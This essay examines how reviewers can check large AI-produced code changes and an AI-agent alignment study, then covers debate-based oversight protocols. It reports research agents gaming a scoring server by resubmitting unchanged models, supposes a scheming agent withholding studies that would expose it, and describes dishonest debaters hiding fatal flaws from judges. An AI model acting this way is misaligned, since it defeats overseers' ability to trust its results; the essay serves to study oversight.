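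To measure the effect of splitting, researchers would have to plant faults in a large AI-written change and randomly assign reviewers to the whole change or a divided version of it. The correlational studies do not do this, and the experiment by di Biase and colleagues did it only for a change of 100 lines.

Even a very short patch can be hard to judge if the relevant facts are elsewhere. Farrag found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests named an existing part of the project outside the change, such as a function the agent could have reused. The true share is probably higher, because the method missed many such references. The measured share rose with project size, at least up to medium-sized projects. A reviewer needs the same knowledge of the surrounding code whether the patch arrives alone or as part of a longer change.

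### How much reading splitting saves

At 250 lines an hour, one reviewer needs 52 hours to read the 13,000-line change. If the author divides it into 200-line patches, the total stays the same but is spread over 65 reviews of 48 minutes each. Under the kernel's guideline of about 15 patches at a time, the author would send four batches of 15 and a fifth of five.

Each review also has a cost that does not depend on length. The reviewer has to open the patch, remember what came before it and write a verdict. If L is the number of lines, r the number a reviewer reads per hour, s the number of lines per patch and c the fixed cost in hours, the total time is

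T = L/r + c × L/s.

The second term grows as the patches shrink. With an assumed fixed cost of ten minutes per patch, the totals are as follows.

| Lines per patch | Reviews | Batches of up to 15 | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 1 | 1 | 52.2 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 1 | 54.2 |
| 200 | 65 | 5 | 62.8 |
| 50 | 260 | 18 | 95.3 |

Splitting a change into 200-line patches therefore saves time only if it lets the reviewer read each line about a fifth faster. That is plausible for a badly tangled change. In the experiment by di Biase and colleagues, however, reviewing two pull requests took about as long as reviewing one, so any gain in reading speed roughly offset the time added by splitting.

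Each piece can add a fixed amount of work for reviewers even when nobody asks them to look at it. In late 2024 Meta tested a tool that wrote AI patches in response to reviewers' comments. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviews took longer when the tool displayed more patches, because reviewers felt responsible for checking them, even though the patches were meant for the people who had written the code. Meta withdrew the tool and then hid the patches from reviewers by default, after which reviews took no longer than usual.

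Splitting has a clearer advantage when the work is bad. If the first batch of 15 patches shows that the design is wrong, the reviewer can stop after 3,000 lines and about 14.5 hours, and the author can revise the rest before anyone reads it. Several people can also divide the patches among themselves, though then perhaps nobody will have read the whole change.

### When the small pieces come from many people

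The 65 patches at least belong to one project that somebody wanted. AI tools also let thousands of people send short, unrequested patches, and nearly all of these pass a size limit.

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for pull requests that maintainers had labeled "AI slop" (low-quality AI-generated work of little value) or something similar. They found 1,786, nearly all from the year before their search ended in July 2026. The median one changed 37 lines in two files, so a 200-line limit would have let more than half through. Maintainers cited unreasonable size as a reason for only 37 of the pull requests, and sometimes they meant the change was too small.

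Size could hardly have distinguished these pull requests from ordinary ones. The researchers compared them with those in a 2014 study, written before AI coding tools existed, and the median number of files was two in both groups. Yet projects merged about 85% of the ordinary pull requests and under 1% of those labeled as slop. Half of the rejected slop pull requests were closed within about six hours. Each may have taken little effort, but the researchers did not measure how long maintainers spent on them.

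Submissions that take only a few minutes each to dismiss can still use up many hours of reviewers' time. Lorenzo Stoakes, who had worried in January about the imbalance between submissions and reviewers, gave up part of his work reviewing the Linux kernel's memory-management code in November 2026. He said that slop now made up about half of what he saw, if not more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. A month earlier, he had described the danger as "1,000 slop submissions that 2 or 3 people have to do something with". Dismissing 1,000 submissions at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, or 28 hours for each of three reviewers, without improving the kernel.

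A Linux Foundation survey suggests that other maintainers are in a similar position. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) reports that respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were slop, or 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors. In those larger projects, 64% of maintainers said that AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews, and burnout had replaced code quality as their main concern. The survey had 234 respondents, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*.

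Raskin and colleagues found labeled slop in only 76 of their 10,000 projects, which seems inconsistent with the survey's figure of a quarter of all pull requests. Their count is a minimum, because they could find only slop that maintainers had labeled in words the search covered. The survey may overestimate the share, if maintainers with the worst experience were more willing to answer it.

The problem may not last. In 2025 the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer program, said AI slop was overwhelming the project's security reporting. By April 2026, according to Help Net Security, he said the slop had stopped and the project was getting more and more good reports, almost all written with AI help. Better models could explain the change, but so could the loss of a financial incentive. Raskin and colleagues cite a January 2026 report that curl was ending its payments for security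 reports.

Reading a larger number of reports would still take time, even if they were all good. One software company's account, *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, compares a project that used AI with one that did not. The AI project had far more pull requests, including almost three times as many large ones, and its reviewers caught fewer bugs. Because the number and size of pull requests both rose, and the two projects were different, the comparison cannot show why reviewers caught fewer bugs.

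### Limits on number

Defenders of a size rule can reply that it was never meant to work alone. The kernel combines it with a limit on outstanding patches and a requirement that submitters understand what they send. Other projects have recently adopted similar limits.

In June 2026, GitHub began letting projects cap the number of pull requests an outside contributor can have open at once (GitHub, 2026). A contributor who reaches the cap has to close one or get one merged before opening another. Drafts do not count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. In August, GitHub extended the caps to whole organizations (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). Pull requests an AI agent opens for someone count toward that person's limit, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Maintainers of Homebrew, a program for installing software,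 told GitHub that the cap let them keep accepting outside work at a level they could manage.

A cap works well against one person who sends too much but does little when many people each send one thing, which describes most of the slop that Raskin and colleagues found. The 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 authors, and the median author had opened one. A limit of one pull request per author across all of GitHub would have stopped 712 pull requests, or 40%. In Click, a Python library with 291 labeled pull requests from 256 authors, it would have stopped only 35. The real cap is looser, because it applies to each project separately and counts only pull requests that are open at the same time.

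A cap on the number of submissions also has to be paired with a limit on their size, and vice versa. GitHub's cap counts pull requests, each of which can contain any number of patches, so an author who has reached it has a reason to combine five small changes into one large one. An author who faces only a size limit has a reason to split a large change into many small ones. The kernel's networking rules avoid the first problem by counting patches instead of series.

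Bloomberg has tried limiting both the size and the number of AI-written changes. *Pomona* (2026) describes a tool that scans the company's code for quality problems and proposes small repairs. A team member started each repair by hand to control how many arrived. The team accepted 32 of the 39 pull requests, 28 of them without further changes. Five of the accepted tasks were at risk of growing too large to review easily, so the tool recorded the extra work as separate tasks for later. This was one team doing routine maintenance. Reviewers left no comments beyond the required approval on 25 of the accepted changes, which may mean that the changes were good or that the reviewers read them quickly.

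### Tests of the submitter's understanding

Requiring authors to understand their work should deter the people a cap doesn't stop, because each of them has to make that effort. According to Carter, 76% of projects' existing AI policies make contributors responsible for testing their work and reviewing it line by line. In the same survey, 61% of contributors said they did both, and only 5% reported little or no review.

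Those answers are hard to reconcile with maintainers' estimates of slop. Most of the authors Raskin and colleagues identified had sent only one pull request, so a few careless people sending many probably don't explain the gap. Careless contributors may not answer surveys, or people may carefully read code they lack the expertise to judge. Either way, a written promise to review the work is not enough.

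Reviewers do want explanations. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), developers rated how willing they were to accept a change without asking for further explanation once it had passed its automated tests. For every kind of change, more developers rated the AI-written version lower than rated it higher. The gap was widest for changes that reorganize code without altering what it does, where 146 people rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher.

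The kernel's approach of asking submitters to defend their work assumes that they write the answers themselves. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the data-processing program Apache DataFusion, writes in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) that his comments often received what looked like unedited AI replies within minutes. Some contributors also sent more than ten pull requests in a day, so the project introduced a cap. Lamb now gives priority to people who use the software, people who have contributed before, and work that other contributors have already approved. He accepts that this makes it harder for newcomers to establish a record.

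A safety team can question a colleague in person, so it can run this test better than Lamb could. It can also control the number of studies better than an open-source project can, because it runs the agents. But the limit should apply to the whole queue rather than to each agent. If the team has time to review two studies a week and runs 50 agents, a cap of one study per agent would still leave it with 50 studies to review.

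GitHub expects a cap to make contributors choose their best work before they submit it. If a research agent does the same under any such limit, the team won't see the results the agent discarded, which is a bigger problem for research than for code. A scheming agent could use the limit as an excuse to leave out the studies that would expose it. Instead of letting agents choose what to submit, the team could require them to register every study before running it, and then choose which ones to read, including some at random.

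## Splitting one AI-produced alignment study into claims

A team that has chosen a study to read still has to decide what counts as one piece of it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that searched for training methods to reduce ten common failures of language models, including deception. People designed the experiment and wrote the paper, but the agents devised the methods and wrote the code for them. The agents had to improve results on several safety tests at once without damaging the model's other abilities, whereas those in Wen and colleagues' earlier weak-to-strong experiment pursued a single score.

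### What the agents did

For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They trained small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, picked a method and wrote a program that could train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate server then scored the result on three to five public benchmarks for that failure. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one more benchmark from them entirely.

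For each benchmark, the server calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The formula matches the PGR of the weak-to-strong experiment, except that the gap runs from the untrained model's score to a perfect one. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gets 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark gets zero overall. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap. The best results for the other failures ranged from 26% for sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) to 96% for reward hacking.

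The agents' unit of work was much like a software patch. Before training, an agent wrote a "mini-paper" explaining the method, the reasons for it and the data. The system froze this text before anyone knew the result. One AI monitor looked for forbidden shortcuts in the code, such as copying answers from a stronger model. Another rejected the method if the code differed materially from the description. Approval covered only that exact code, so any edit needed new approval.

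Nobody is likely to read all 1,601 mini-papers, because at 20 minutes each that would take more than 500 hours. Most readers will see only the headline claims, which the paper illustrates using deception as the example. These claims are that the agents improved safety scores while preserving general capability, and that their best method remained safer in a multi-turn behavioral audit, worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and beat ideas from experienced researchers.

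### Checking the headline claims

A kernel reviewer would send back the first claim because it combines two, "safety scores rose" and "capability survived." These need different tests, and either could be true without the other.

The claim about safety scores is the easiest to check. Chen and colleagues published the code and the benchmarks, so a reviewer can train the model again and score it. For deception, three fresh training runs, each scored on three benchmarks, should take no more than about six hours on one GPU. The 82% is the best result from 163 methods, so it may be partly luck, and the new runs would show how much. The claim assumes only that the scoring program works as described, and it would still hold if every other claim were false.

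Fresh runs would also expose the most common kind of cheating in the study, in which the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping that random variation would raise its score. A monitor and a follow-up review identified 39 cheating methods, and 26 were of this kind. The resulting scores are genuine, so a reviewer who checked only the scores would find nothing wrong.

Some checks need only a calculator. The paper's results chart gives the number of methods for each failure, and these numbers add up to 1,660 instead of 1,601. The two totals may count slightly different things, but a reviewer could reasonably ask why they differ.

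The capability claim is weaker than it sounds, though it looks just as easy to check. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. With a few hundred questions per test, a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before they rejected the method.

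The instruction-following score fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop on its own was small enough to be chance, so each method passed. But if training had no effect on this skill, each score would be as likely to rise as to fall, and the probability of ten drops would be about 1 in 1,000. The results are not fully independent, because the methods share five base models and the same 200 questions. Even counting each base model only once, the probability of five drops out of five would be about 3%. A reviewer who judged the methods one at a time would have approved all ten and missed the pattern.

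Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their check can rule out only a collapse in capability. In the web version, they write that the methods "largely" preserve capability, but the paper's abstract omits that qualifier. Testing the abstract's stronger claim would take more questions. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a drop of 3 points instead of 12 takes about 16 times as many, or 3,200.

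For the audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented situations that might lead the model to deceive, conversed with it, and rated its worst behavior from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). In three-turn audits, the untrained model averaged 7.5 and the winning method 5.7, so the method is safer, as claimed. But it closed only about 28% of the gap between 7.5 and a perfect 1, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. The audit can register larger gains, since the rating for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes, fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or about 86% of the gap. A deception method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, so the audit gives no reason to prefer the winner.

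People could settle the audit claim by grading a random sample of the conversations without knowing which model produced each one. Human grading would help because the same AI model acted as both auditor and judge, so a form of deception it tends to overlook could escape it in both roles. The audit claim does not depend on the benchmark scores being right, because the audit would have compared the same two models even if the scoring server had been faulty.

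Some of the apparent success behind the claim about a larger model may come from how the researchers chose the method. They took the leading methods for deception, picked the one that did best on the hidden benchmark, and tested it on the larger model with that same benchmark. The audit is a cleaner test because nobody used it to choose a method, and there too the larger models did no worse with the agents' methods than without them. Even so, the larger model has only 9 billion parameters and belongs to the same family as the smaller one.

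A kernel reviewer would treat the result of another experiment in the paper as a claim separate from this one, because it used different training data and a different score. In that experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 made training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

The comparison with people is the hardest to interpret. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas and had up to eight hours for each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. But the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and saw every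 score. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison.

Testing whether the agents are better researchers would require giving people the same server and as many attempts. The existing evidence supports a narrower claim about cost. At the study's rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding computing, and eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. A team can therefore get a full search by agents for less than it would pay for one idea from a human researcher. This claim also depends on the capability check, because a stricter check might have disqualified some of the agents' winning methods.

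### What a rerun cannot settle

None of these tests shows whether the benchmarks measure deception. The study defines deception as a model stating, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false. The agents tried to improve three benchmarks for this failure, and all three are parts of a single benchmark, MASK, which compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally.

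Before admitting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 of the model's responses. This check would catch a badly broken benchmark but could easily miss a moderately faulty one. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 25 would contain no wrong labels about 28% of the time.

The definition matters for judging the winning method. Its training data included pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. For example, one prompt named Canberra as Australia's capital and the other named Sydney. The model learned to correct the false statement and continue from the true one. It may have become more honest in general, or it may have learned to correct false facts in prompts while remaining just as willing to lie about its own actions. A reviewer can't find out which by rerunning the scores. Someone has to decide what other kinds of lie to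 test, and the researchers deliberately chose a hidden benchmark that tests the same kind.

Other results in the study show that a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to others. When agents had only one prompt injection benchmark to improve, their winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on a second benchmark but only 2.0% on a third, and on a fourth the model did worse than before training (−11.9%). In a similar experiment on jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests), the winning methods produced almost no average gain on benchmarks the agents had not worked on.

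If the deception benchmarks measure the wrong thing, the claims about scores, the larger model and the human ideas are still true of the scores, but they are no longer evidence about deception. The audit claim is less vulnerable to this problem, but not safe, because the auditor was instructed to elicit the same behavior as the benchmarks. Approving the claims separately would therefore hide an assumption they share, as in the example of ten studies and one method.

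### Kernel rules as rules for claims

Most of the kernel's rules have a counterpart for research.

| Kernel rule | Rule for claims | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Make one logical change per patch | Make one claim at a time, with an agreed test | A trade-off between safety and capability belongs to neither claim alone |
| Justify each patch on its own merits | Give the result, the test and the margin of error | A result may matter only because of the conclusion it supports |
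| Name the patches this one depends on | Name the claims and assumptions this one depends on | Authors often leave out what they mean by a word such as "deception" |
| Leave a working kernel after every patch | Make each claim hold even if the author withdraws the later ones | No program can run half an argument |
| Put new code to use immediately | Try a new measure on known cases immediately | For scheming, researchers may have only artificial cases |
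| Renew approval after a substantial change | Freeze the wording and review any change to it | Nobody can word an unexpected finding in advance |
| Leave out discarded attempts | Keep a record of them | The record may be too long to read |

The rule that the kernel must work after every patch is the hardest to apply to research claims. A maintainer can start the machine after six of ten patches, but after three of five claims a reviewer can only ask what a reader would be entitled to believe if the paper stopped there. The August study does fairly well on this test, since "these methods raise these scores on small models" is worth knowing even if the other claims fail. But the test can't show whether the claims support the conclusion, because all five could be true of a model that lies about its own actions.

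Bisection fails for a related reason. Suppose a company trains a model with the winning method and later finds it deceiving users. The company cannot bisect the claims to find which one led to the mistake, because they do not form a history with a midpoint. The larger-model result does not include the audit result the way patch 500 includes patch 499. Both bear directly on the conclusion, and both depend on the definition of deception. Git can handle branches, but nobody can run "the argument without the audit" the way a tester runs an earlier kernel. The company would have to examine each claim, starting with the assumptions that most of them share, and might find that every claim was true but people drew the wrong conclusion from them.

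A method closer to bisection does work for the parts of a study that are programs. In further runs on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted what the agents could change. Agents that could choose any data but had to use plain training on example answers closed at most 4.5% of the gap. When they could also use one additional training objective, the figure rose to 18.7%, and with no restrictions it reached 26.4%. The training objective seems to have mattered more than the data, though each figure comes from a single run.

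### Systems that check research claim by claim

Several groups have built software that splits research into claims and checks them. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lists every separately verifiable claim in a paper and records the sentence each came from. The system then compares the claims with earlier research, works through derivations, inspects the code and sometimes runs it. It labels each claim Supported, Flawed, Questioned (the authors might be able to resolve the doubt) or Unverified.

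On 300 papers, FactReview assigned the same status as human annotators to 79.2% of claims, compared with 72.8% for OpenAI's Codex given the same instructions. FactReview wrongly marked 6.8% of the flawed or questionable claims as Supported, while Codex did so for 15.3%. On the 52 AI-generated papers, FactReview's rate for this error was 8.4%. The papers contained about ten such claims each on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that FactReview marks at least one of ten such claims as Supported is roughly even. The results may also overstate FactReview's accuracy somewhat, because its own software proposed the list of claims that the annotators corrected.

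Only 28 of the papers had code available. FactReview completed an experiment for 14 of these by running the code, and for 8 the result matched the conditions of a claim closely enough to count as evidence. Missing data and broken software environments caused many of the failures. A safety team could avoid most of them by requiring its own agents to submit everything needed to rerun a study.

Ten graduate students found an average of 9.4 known problems per paper in 25 minutes with FactReview's report, compared with 5.6 in 96 minutes without it. But the study does not show that splitting papers into claims caused the improvement, because Codex also worked claim by claim and FactReview gathered evidence in a more organized way.

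*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares judging the parts with judging the whole. The system checks peer reviewers' comments, which sometimes misstate what a paper contains. A language model without access to the paper rewrites each comment as one to six explicit premises. A cheaper model, Jev, then estimates the probability that each premise is true, and the lowest probability becomes the comment's score.

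Song and colleagues measured how often a system rated a randomly chosen faulty comment as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 50%. They compared PremiseCheck with GPT-5.5, which read the whole paper and judged each comment in one step.

| Type of review | Premise by premise | Whole comment |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 63.0% | 63.2% |
| Machine learning | 68.7% | 66.9% |
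| Natural science | 67.5% | 67.8% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and none of the scores is high. PremiseCheck's advantage was that it cost about half as much.

That comparison changes two things at once, because the two approaches also used different models to read the paper. On the language-processing reviews, GPT-5.5 scored 62.7% when it checked the premises itself, so splitting did not improve the stronger model's score. Jev improved from 49.9% on whole comments to 63.0% on premises. Splitting therefore allowed a weak judge to match a strong one, which is encouraging for a team whose reviewers are less capable than its research agents. Scores fell by 2 to 6 points when weaker language models did the splitting, so that step still needed some skill.

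The benefit disappeared when the test included errors of judgment, such as treating a trivial concern as important. On the natural-science reviews, PremiseCheck then scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.5 scored 57.8% on whole comments. On the machine learning reviews, PremiseCheck scored 59.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%, though that test contained only 16 errors. A review comment or a safety study can overstate the importance of its premises even when they are all true. Deciding whether a benchmark measures deception also requires this kind of judgment.

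A team can use both approaches. When the systems could see all of a reviewer's comments together, PremiseCheck scored 69.0%, GPT-5.5 judging whole comments scored 67.8%, and combining them scored 71.5%. Each evidently caught some errors the other missed.

### Errors made in the splitting

Splitting can introduce new mistakes. Three annotators examined 164 of PremiseCheck's failures and traced 59 to the rewriting step. In 40 of these, the system raised a false alarm because the premise added something the reviewer had not claimed, referred to the wrong thing, or depended on a vague word. In the other 19, the rewriting dropped or weakened the faulty part of the comment, so the rest passed. In two further failures, no single premise contained the error. The annotators agreed only moderately about causes, so the exact counts are uncertain.

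FactReview has a similar weakness. Human reviewers accepted only 72.6% of the additional claims it extracted that they had not listed themselves.

For a safety team, a weakened claim is worse than a false alarm, which wastes a reviewer's time, because readers will apply the weakened claim's approval to the original. A reviewer would approve "capability does not collapse" on the evidence of the August study, and a reader might take that approval to cover "capability is preserved". An agent that splits its own study into claims can choose the easier wording every time.

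*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) proposes a procedure to prevent this. It distinguishes the author's claim from the artifact that a tool actually checks, such as a formal theorem or a statistical script, because the two may not match. The procedure therefore freezes the list of claims before any tool runs. Each tool must work from the frozen wording, not another tool's version, and the system translates each artifact back into an ordinary sentence for comparison with the claim. An auditor may also change one number or assumption and run the check again. If the check still passes when the change should have made it fail, the check doesn't depend on that part of the claim.

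When a claim could be true on one reading and false on another, the system tests both. In a test run in October 2026, Eigner and colleagues tried this on the statement that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. Two of the three tools refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, and the third could not decide either. A person then has to say which reading was meant. People also set the claims at the start, rule on mismatches between claims and artifacts, and accept or reject the final verdicts.

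Eigner and colleagues have not measured the procedure's accuracy. They ran the tools on two short claims and did not run the later audit. One AI system also wrote the versions for all three tools, so it could have misread a claim the same way three times.

The procedure would still have helped with the August study. "Preserving general capability" could mean that no score falls by more than about 12 points, which the study supports. It could also mean that scores do not fall at all, which the ten drops in instruction-following make doubtful. The researchers froze each agent's mini-paper before its result came in, but the mini-papers contain no conclusions. If the researchers had also published in advance how many points a model could lose before its capability no longer counted as preserved, readers would know which claim the evidence was meant to support.

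## Can a long argument be checked one step at a time?

Most of the claims in the August study are independent of each other, so one could be false and the others still true. In a chain of reasoning, each step relies on earlier ones, and the conclusion depends on all of them. An example is "the monitor sees every action, it flags every dangerous one, and a person reads every flag, so no dangerous action goes unnoticed."

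Small doubts about individual steps add up quickly, as they did in the seven-part safety case that Barrett and colleagues examined. If each of 20 independent steps is 95% likely to be right, the probability that all are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To be 95% sure of a conclusion that needs 100 independent steps, a team would have to be about 99.95% sure of each.

Checking a sample of steps gives little protection when a single false step is enough to break the argument. If one step in a hundred is false, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a 10% chance of finding it. If ten were false, ten checks would find at least one of them about 67% of the time, so sampling suits arguments that fail only when many steps are wrong. Checking every step creates a different problem, because reviewers also make mistakes. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps would raise at least one false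 alarm in about 87% of flawless hundred-step arguments.

Errors in AI work are often not independent either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can store a wrong result and reuse it, so one error affects several later steps. Each later step may follow correctly from the stored result, and a reviewer who checked only those steps would find nothing wrong. The paper also cites a survey of 86 deployed AI systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If each step is 95% reliable and errors are independent, even a ten-step run succeeds only about 60% of the time.

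A proof checker avoids these problems by checking every step, but few arguments outside mathematics and software can be written in its language. So researchers have looked for ways a person can catch a false step by checking very few of them.

### How debate narrows a dispute to one step

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second AI system to find the step that needs checking. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Developers would use the verdicts to train both.

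Suppose Alice, one of the systems, claims to know how many primes there are below a million. The judge cannot count them, so Alice must also say how many are below 500,000, which determines her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice splits that half the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up and whether that number is prime.

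The method resembles bisection, except that the judge relies on Bob, instead of a test run, to point to the faulty half.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large pull request might go. One system writes the code, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a software library, saying the library behaves differently. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation covers another version. A person can quickly look up which version is installed without reading the rest of the pull request.

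Irving and colleagues proved that, in theory, debate lets a judge limited to quick checks settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is playing perfectly in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that inspecting a small part of the debate can be enough for the judge, even for complex problems.

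These results assume that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the error, and that the judge gets the last step right. With real systems and people, debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether that holds in a given setting. In their first experiment, two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing a few of its pixels to a simple classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the debaters could not lie about a pixel's color, so the experiment did not test whether a judge can recognize a false statement.

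### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics questions in which people played both the debaters and the judges. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. Mathematicians can prove that it is not prime with a test that does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it is prime picks a number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but cannot say which without finding a factor, which is far too hard. Dividing the claims into smaller ranges does not help, because almost every range contains no factor. A judge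 who picked a range and searched it would almost certainly find that the dishonest debater was right about it.

When Alice and Bob argued about the primes below a million, Bob could find the error by counting the primes in each half. Here both debaters know there is an error, but neither can find it.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest proof is much simpler. The physics arguments were more troubling because the honest ones looked much like the dishonest ones. Two honest arguments had reached around 30 claims each when they were less than half written. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, a level Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. In both kinds of debate, the judge sees a complicated argument that one side trusts and the other calls flawed without being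 able to say where, and any step the judge checks will probably be correct.

Barnes and Christiano did find remedies for some simpler tricks. A dishonest debater could make several true claims that together gave a false impression. The honest debater had to challenge one of the claims, but none of them was false. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer the claims best supported, so that the honest debater could dispute the inference instead. A similar rule would let a reviewer of alignment research object that ten correct studies do not support their conclusion, though someone would still have to notice the problem.

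Making the honest debater write out the whole argument would not solve the problem either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person could judge may be too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own reasoning was short. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must therefore be fairly small, or stay correct unless it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

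### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded by giving Bob an easier job. He now only estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw.

Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that her answer is correct. Alice then splits her argument into a few subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each. She chooses one subclaim on which she thinks he is wrong, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. They continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly. Alice gains points if Bob's estimates are inconsistent with each other, or with the person's verdict, in the direction she predicted. Bob loses whatever she gains. Errors found later are worth more points, so an honest Alice who finally catches Bob in an error can make up for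 earlier losses.

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Nine times out of ten, Alice will pick a true subclaim, where his estimate is off by only ten percentage points, and she has no way to do better. If she hides the flaw again among ten smaller subclaims, his error shrinks to about one percentage point. Alice also gets an initial score based on how likely Bob thinks her answer is, and he can give a false answer a low probability even if he can't refute it.

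Under the main theorem, if Alice knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is "stable," she can secure a certain average payoff whatever Bob does. If she often gives wrong answers, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff below that level without using much more computation than she does. Training the systems to maximize their payoffs should therefore push Alice toward correct answers. The limit on Bob's computation stays small only if Alice makes few subclaims per round, because it grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q) for q subclaims. Going from five subclaims to ten multiplies it by 65,536.

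Stability measures how much the conclusion depends on any one subclaim. Let ε be the largest chance that any subclaim's answer is wrong. An argument is stable with value ρ if the chance that the conclusion is wrong is at most ρ × ε, even if the errors are correlated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies found effective. With 60 studies, 40 favor the drug, and the majority disappears only if at least ten of those 40 are wrong. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, two of the 40 will be wrong on average, so the chance that ten or more are wrong can't exceed 2/10, or 20%. That is four times 5%, so ρ is 4.

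For a chain of 20 steps, ρ is 20, because one error is enough to break the argument. If each step has a 5% chance of being wrong, the bound on the chance that the argument fails is 20 × 5%, or 100%, which offers no assurance. Splitting the chain in half repeatedly does not help, because each split has a ρ of 2, and over the five rounds needed to reach single steps these multiply to 32.

The bound also applies when studies share an assumption. If the 40 favorable drug studies all rely on a method that has a 10% chance of being worthless, the conclusion has at most a 40% chance of being wrong. That limit stays the same if researchers add hundreds more studies in the same proportions, so a team using the bound would not become overconfident by counting the same evidence many times.

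The protocol rejects a true answer if Alice can find only unstable arguments for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot tell true answers from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable. The kernel maintainers can also reject good work when they refuse what they cannot review. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, which depend on every step, and use debate for uncertain evidence.

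The theorem's proof was itself a long argument with a hidden flaw. The first version, from June 2025, defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three other researchers found and fixed the error, and they were added as authors on the corrected version of July 2026.

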